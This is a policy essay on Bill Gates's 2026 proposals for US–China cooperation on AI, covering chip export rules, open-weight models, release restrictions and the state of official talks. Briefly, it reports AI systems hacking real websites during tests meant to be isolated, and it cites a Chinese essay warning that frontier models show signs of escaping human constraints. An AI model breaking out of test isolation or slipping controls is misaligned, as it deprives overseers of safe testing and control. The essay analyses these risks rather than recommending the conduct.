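Gates's remark about open software needs a similar qualification. Feng (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans on Chinese open source models* that Chinese open-weight models are spreading abroad, alarming officials in Washington. Their spread makes it hard for any country to keep the models to itself. But people still need chips to run them, so open software does little to limit the dominance of a country with several times more computing power, which can run more copies, serve more customers and try more experiments.

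### The November 2026 rule and Moonshot

A rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security took effect on 19 November 2026. It is meant to stop companies from getting around limits on chip exports by renting remote access to the chips in third countries (BIS, 2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to Chinese companies.

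The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. About 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide that much, which is small by the standards of frontier training. Morrison Foerster explains that the limit applies to linked data centres as a group, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting the work between connected sites. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

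Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to unnamed people in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That complete cut-off has not yet happened. Z.AI's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, is already late, though one source blamed this partly on American companies' defences against distillation. The new rule could delay it further, into 2027.

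Suppose each major Moonshot model is three months behind the frontier at release, and the frontier then advances steadily. If releases are six months apart, the gap grows from three months to nine and averages six, while if they are twelve months apart, it grows from three to fifteen and averages nine. Smaller updates would narrow the gap between major releases, and another Chinese laboratory might release something better in the meantime. But if a laboratory is short of chips, its models might also be further behind at release.

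The reported effect on Moonshot is the best recent evidence against reading Gates's 2025 remarks to mean that Chinese chips had already replaced American ones. If they had, losing access to data centres abroad would not double the company's development time.

### What a short lead means for joint rules

A lead of three to nine months gives companies time to fix software flaws before rivals can exploit them, and gives a government time to test a model and prepare for others like it. But if only American companies had to hold back a dangerous model, a Chinese laboratory could release something similar within the year, perhaps as an open-weight model, so the American rule would only delay the danger. Gates's view of the race therefore leads fairly directly to rules that include China, and helps explain why he wants limits on open release.

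Supporters of strict controls draw a different conclusion from the same worry. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and others argue that the United States can safely slow its own frontier development only if China slows down in parallel. Chip controls could slow China without Beijing's agreement. This is a serious alternative to what Gates wants, and the Moonshot forecast suggests that it could work for a while. But China would have good reason to use that time to build its own chips, which inspectors would find harder to track than American ones, because American chips leave export and sales records.

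The two approaches may also conflict. Yu reported that the dispute over Moonshot was threatening US–China cooperation on AI. A government that thinks the other side wants to keep it permanently behind has little reason to accept limits. Controls might instead give Washington something to trade for China's agreement, a possibility Gates does not address in his published remarks on chips.

His argument depends most on the assumption that followers will keep catching up. Rhodium Group identifies the main disagreement as whether AI that builds its own successors would give the leader a decisive advantage or have only gradual effects. If the advantage is decisive, a lead of a few months could become permanent, and both governments would have a much stronger reason to race than Gates's account implies. Even then, the lead would protect a country only from its rival, not from losing control of its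 own systems, a danger Gates had added to his list by August 2026.

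## Gates's proposals for US–China rules on AI

In 2026 Gates made five proposals that require the United States and China to act together, or at least one after the other. He made the first three on 26 August, when he published his essay on AI and Reuters ran an interview with him. He added a fourth in September and a fifth in his December letter to Congress.

| Proposal | Who acts | What they would do | How anyone would check |
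|---|---|---|---|
| International body (August) | Countries with leading AI developers or control of key supplies, to begin with | Agree on shared norms, then build an organisation to manage AI | Partly on the model of nuclear inspections |
| Release restriction (August) | The United States, then China | Keep potentially dangerous models from being released | Not stated, though public releases are easy to see |
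| Biological monitoring (August) | All countries | Track AI's ability to create molecules and carry out biological attacks | The monitoring is itself the check, but he names no inspectors |
| Computing aid (September) | The United States and China | Give about 5% of data-centre computing to poor countries | Not stated |
| Letter to Congress (December) | Congress and US regulators, with China on shared risks | Ban very powerful models with removable safeguards, and cooperate on cyber and biological risks by the 2027 G7 summit | Safety evaluations before release, for companies under US law |

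### A new international body

Gates wants an international organisation that borrows from nuclear weapons inspections, aviation rules and the ozone treaties, according to the technology news site GeekWire. He wrote that countries will have their own regulators but "will still be exposed to risks that cross borders", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bill Gates calls for creation of global body*.

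The nuclear model fits the United States and China worst. Most countries declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check the declarations on site. As recognised nuclear-weapon states, both countries open only the civilian sites they choose, and the agency has never had the access to them that an AI inspectorate would need. American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites under their arms treaties, but China was not a party to them.

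Aviation looks like a more promising precedent. A United Nations agency sets minimum standards, each country certifies its own aircraft and airlines, and other countries can turn away planes from a country that falls short. Under a similar system for AI, each government might test its own companies' models by a common method. Neither the US nor China would then have to show its best models to the other's inspectors, which both would probably refuse to do for fear of theft.

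The ozone agreements are the best precedent for one country acting first. The United States banned most uses of ozone-destroying chemicals in spray cans in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol limited them internationally. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund later helped poorer members, including China, pay for the change. But manufacturers found affordable substitutes for the chemicals, whereas a country that gives up ground in AI might lose far more.

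In *Guest essay*, an abridged version of the August text, Gates wrote that he expects the framework to take years, and that the countries with the leading developers and "critical parts of the supply chain" should start meeting now, before competition makes it harder. A small group could move faster than the United Nations, but it would have to address the status of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips and which Beijing keeps out of most international bodies. The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) avoids this problem by admitting "economies" and calling Taiwan "Chinese Taipei", and an AI group might have to do the same.

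### Restricting releases and monitoring biology

A body that takes years to build would come too late for the next few frontier models, so Gates's nearer-term idea matters more. He told Reuters that China might agree to restrict releases of potentially dangerous models if the United States took the initiative. "The whole world would go along with that," he said. Under such a restriction, a company could keep developing a model that regulators judged too dangerous but could not release it.

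In December, Gates asked Congress for a ban on removable safeguards, which in practice would mostly affect open-weight models. A company could still sell access to such a model on its own servers, where it can watch for misuse and close accounts. At a *Financial Times* summit on 4 November, Gates said open models particularly worried him because anyone can remove both the safeguards and the monitoring. He warned that a biological incident involving AI could do far more damage than COVID-19.

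Dastin noted that the Trump administration had already exercised some control over the distribution of powerful models such as Anthropic's Fable 5. Gates would make this kind of control a rule instead of an occasional intervention.

A release restriction would not cover everything Gates fears. He told Dastin that people should find recent security incidents shocking. The article's examples are AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that hacked real websites during tests that were supposed to be isolated. A rule about release would not stop a model from misbehaving during testing, or a government from using an unreleased model to attack another country. It would mainly keep dangerous tools away from criminals and terrorists, who depend on what others publish. For models that get out of control, Gates said in November that governments should do more on safeguards and third-party audits.

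In the Reuters interview, he also suggested that countries monitor AI's ability to create molecules and carry out biological attacks. He argued that this would not hinder any country's technology industry. That is plausible if monitoring means only testing models and reporting the results. But if a bad result leads to restrictions, they will hinder someone, because the ability to design a useful molecule is close to the ability to design a poisonous one. The Beijing institute his foundation supports, for example, uses AI to look for drugs. In the August essay, he conceded a similar problem with cyberattacks, where nobody has managed to separate harmful abilities from benign ones.

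Sharing the results is also difficult, because a government that reports exactly how its best model fails a biological test shows its rival what the model can do and may show terrorists what to try. The two sides would probably have to share test methods and broad conclusions but withhold the details.

In November Gates proposed a safer kind of monitoring, which checks air, sewage and blood for outbreaks. It would detect a new disease whether or not AI helped make it, and each country could run it without trusting the other. It would detect a pathogen only after it had begun to spread, so it would limit the harm from an attack but not prevent one.

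### Computing for poor countries

Under the September proposal, both countries would give about 5% of their data-centre computing to poor countries as a form of aid. The proposal comes from Gates's concern that AI will be either a great equaliser or a great source of injustice. It would do little by itself to make models safer.

An equal percentage cut has some appeal for rivals because it doesn't change their relative strength. Suppose the United States has seven units of computing power and China has one, which is roughly the ratio Rhodium Group projected for 2027 under the looser of the two American policies it considered. If each gives up 5%, the United States loses 0.35 units and keeps 6.65, while China loses 0.05 and keeps 0.95, so the ratio is still seven to one. The United States would give up seven times as much computing power, but China might feel the loss more because it is short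 of chips.

Data-centre operators already meter their customers' use, so they would have records of the donated computing. Deciding what counts would be harder, because an hour on an old chip is worth much less than an hour on a new one, and a company could offer the hours that nobody else wants. Private companies also own most American data centres, so the US government would have to pay or compel them to take part. If the two governments managed it, the computing might give poorer countries a reason to join the international body, as the ozone fund gave them a reason to accept limits on chemicals.

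### What Gates leaves undefined

The largest gap is the lack of a clear danger threshold. A company could not tell from "potentially dangerous" and "sufficiently powerful" whether it may release a particular model. The Taiwanese news portal Yam reported that the letter calls for mandatory evaluations in high-risk areas such as biological harm, loss of control and cybersecurity. A regulator would still need to set a pass mark for each area and revise it regularly, since Gates wrote in *My open letter to Congress about AI* that there is no limit to how much better than people AI can become.

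Gates told Dastin that the central question is which criteria would trigger which action. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a testing body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the industry-run organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Gates said that such a model would do, but that arguing about it was "a silly conversation", like choosing a restaurant in which to discuss taxation. He is right that the criteria should come first, but he has not proposed any.

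Gates does not say who would do the inspecting. A restriction on releasing models needs fewer inspectors than a limit on training, because anyone can download an open-weight model and test it. Checking a model before release is harder because inspectors need access to an unpublished model. In November he suggested that the US government set common benchmarks for judging companies' internal safeguards and monitoring. If China adopted the same benchmarks, each government could check its own companies, but each would have to trust the other's results.

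Penalties are also missing. Nuclear violations can go to the UN Security Council, where both the United States and China have a veto. Trade sanctions are possible, but the two countries already restrict a good deal of trade with each other over technology. The simplest penalty would be to let each side lift its own restriction if the other broke the agreement. This wouldn't require a court, but it would allow a second dangerous release in response to the first.

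The best model that anyone can download is Chinese, so a US ban that bound only American developers would not cover it. Congress could also forbid American companies to host or use Chinese open-weight models. That would reduce their use in legitimate American businesses, which are not the users Gates is worried about, but it would not remove copies from servers abroad or from the laptop of somebody planning an attack. Only China can stop a Chinese company from publishing a model.

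China would also give up more than the United States by agreeing. The leading American companies already keep the weights of their best models private, so a ban on removable safeguards would affect them little. Chinese companies have won users around the world by giving their weights away. Beijing might therefore see an American restriction on open release as an attempt to get China to abandon a successful export.

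### "The US first" and the argument of 2023

In 2023 Gates argued that if you pause only the good guys, you probably hurt yourself. In 2026 he wanted the United States to restrict releases before China had agreed to anything. These positions can be consistent because the first concerns pausing training and the second concerns holding back releases. A company that stops training loses time it cannot get back, while one that holds back a release can still improve the model and use it internally. The lost sales will hurt an AI company that is spending heavily, but the country keeps most of its technical lead.

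Compliance is also easier to observe, because a laboratory can hide or at least disguise a training run but cannot secretly publish a model to the world. The check is imperfect, since a laboratory could quietly share a model with selected customers, or let the weights leak and deny responsibility. It is still much better than any check available for the 2023 pause.

Whether the United States should expect to gain by restricting AI first depends partly on how much it would lose if China didn't follow. Let *b* be the benefit to the United States if China matches its restriction, *c* the loss from restricting alone, and *q* the probability that China follows. Going first is worth *qb* − (1 − *q*)*c* on average, which is positive when *q* is greater than *c*/(*b* + *c*). If the benefit is four times the loss, the probability must be above one in five. If the two are equal, as they might be with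 a pause in training, it must be above one in two. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how somebody could reject a pause and support a release restriction without changing his opinion of China.

The United States could also set a time limit. If China had not acted after six months, say, American companies could release the models they had held back.

Gates also seems to have become more hopeful about China. He predicted on NBC that China would want safeguards for its own protection, but this is conjecture. He has not cited any Chinese official who promised to match an American restriction, and China might want to avoid attacks but still be unwilling to give up open release. His 2023 worry therefore still applies, though less strongly, because attackers could turn to Chinese models if China did not adopt similar restrictions.

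### The official talks

The two governments had reached one understanding on AI before Gates made his proposals. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggested building on it with an official dialogue about military AI. The understanding does not provide for inspections, and it asked neither side to give up anything it was known to want. It shows that the two governments can agree on a principle, but agreeing to withhold a product is much harder.

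Talks under President Trump have been frequent but have had little substance. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September 2026, days before Xi's state visit to Washington. In *Xi leaves Washington with trade truce extended to January*, Stan (2026) called their meeting the first formal US–China talks on AI, although officials from the two countries had held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The American side proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security. China's commerce ministry later said that the delegations had agreed on several issues but did not name them.

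At the White House that week, Xi told Trump that AI must stay under human control and that the two countries could work together to prevent its misuse. According to the Chinese readout, Trump replied that they should keep talking. They signed no AI agreement there or during Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Neither government mentioned the alert system in its official statements that week.

An alert system is more modest than anything Gates proposed, but it might be a sensible place to start. Neither country would have to hold back a model, and the system would show whether each was willing to tell the other about an embarrassing failure. If they cannot do that, they are unlikely to exchange biological test results.

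Trump travelled to China again in November for the APEC summit in Shenzhen. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xi promoted cooperation on AI as Trump arrived, amid new American chip restrictions. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi repeated that AI should remain under human control.

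In public, at least, Xi was asking for cooperation on safety and Trump was declining, which is nearly the reverse of what Gates's critics would have predicted in 2023. However, Xi risked little by asking, because he could be fairly confident that Trump would not accept.

Better evidence of Chinese concern appeared the same month in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. Its essay "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?" (November 2026) warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to "Trump on superintelligence" (LessWrong, November 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, considered this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The party does not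 use *Qiushi* to air fringe opinions, so the essay makes it more likely that at least part of the leadership fears losing control of AI. This supports Gates's guess about China's motives, but the essay does not commit China to any rule.

Gates had hoped to put his case to Xi in person. He told Dastin that Xi "might be surprised by how vehement I am", and his spokesperson said that staff were working to finalise a second meeting, during a trip tentatively planned for November. No known report shows that the trip or the meeting took place.

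### Reactions in China and the United States

The Chinese foreign ministry did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Gates's plans in August. Chinese media have covered him generously, especially when he criticises Washington. The news site ifeng led its report on his November speech with the charge that the Trump administration's inaction exposes the world to biological weapons.

The same site seems to have made the proposal in Gates's December letter sound stronger than it was. It reported that Gates thought the United States, China and other major countries needed common rules on cyber and biological risks, and should try to make progress before the next G7 summit. It credited Axios, but Fried's article there mentioned only international cooperation that included China. Yam described a dialogue with China. Common rules would be a much larger achievement than a dialogue, and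 the summit is an odd target date for progress on either because China is not a G7 member.

Beijing may also prefer a different forum from Gates's small group of AI powers, which would give China an equal place beside the United States but leave out most of the developing countries whose support China seeks at the UN. The 2025 study of US–China collaboration found that the two governments disagree about how far the UN should set the rules and which values those rules should reflect. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the gap as growing in the weeks before Gates published his essay.

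The Trump administration is the more immediate obstacle. Trump has dismissed an attempt to write AI guidelines for the G20 as a globalist plot and wants the industry to regulate itself. Gates said in November that there was little point in acting without the United States, that the world was therefore deadlocked, and that the only question was how many bad incidents it would take to change the administration's mind. His plan needs the United States to move first, which is probably why he turned to Congress a month later. Congress could pass the domestic restriction but cannot negotiate with Xi.

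Other American sceptics distrust China more than they distrust regulation. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), a defence think tank, argued in July that China has consistently taken the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to prevent their enforcement. It expected AI regulations, particularly any that China proposed, to handicap the United States more than China. NIPP was not writing about Gates, but its objection applies to his proposals, especially to an inspection regime that China could obstruct.

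The ozone treaty offers some evidence on both sides. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of a banned chemical were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The factories broke the rules, as NIPP might have expected. But instruments outside the country detected the emissions, which fell after the findings became public. A forbidden open-weight release would be even easier to detect, but by then people would have copied the model, and no crackdown could recall it.

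Some Americans want more than Gates proposes. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research (AI doing the work of AI researchers) through international coordination. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its talks with China to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare verification measures. Much of the technical work on verification could begin before China agrees to anything, because American engineers can test inspection methods on American data centres.
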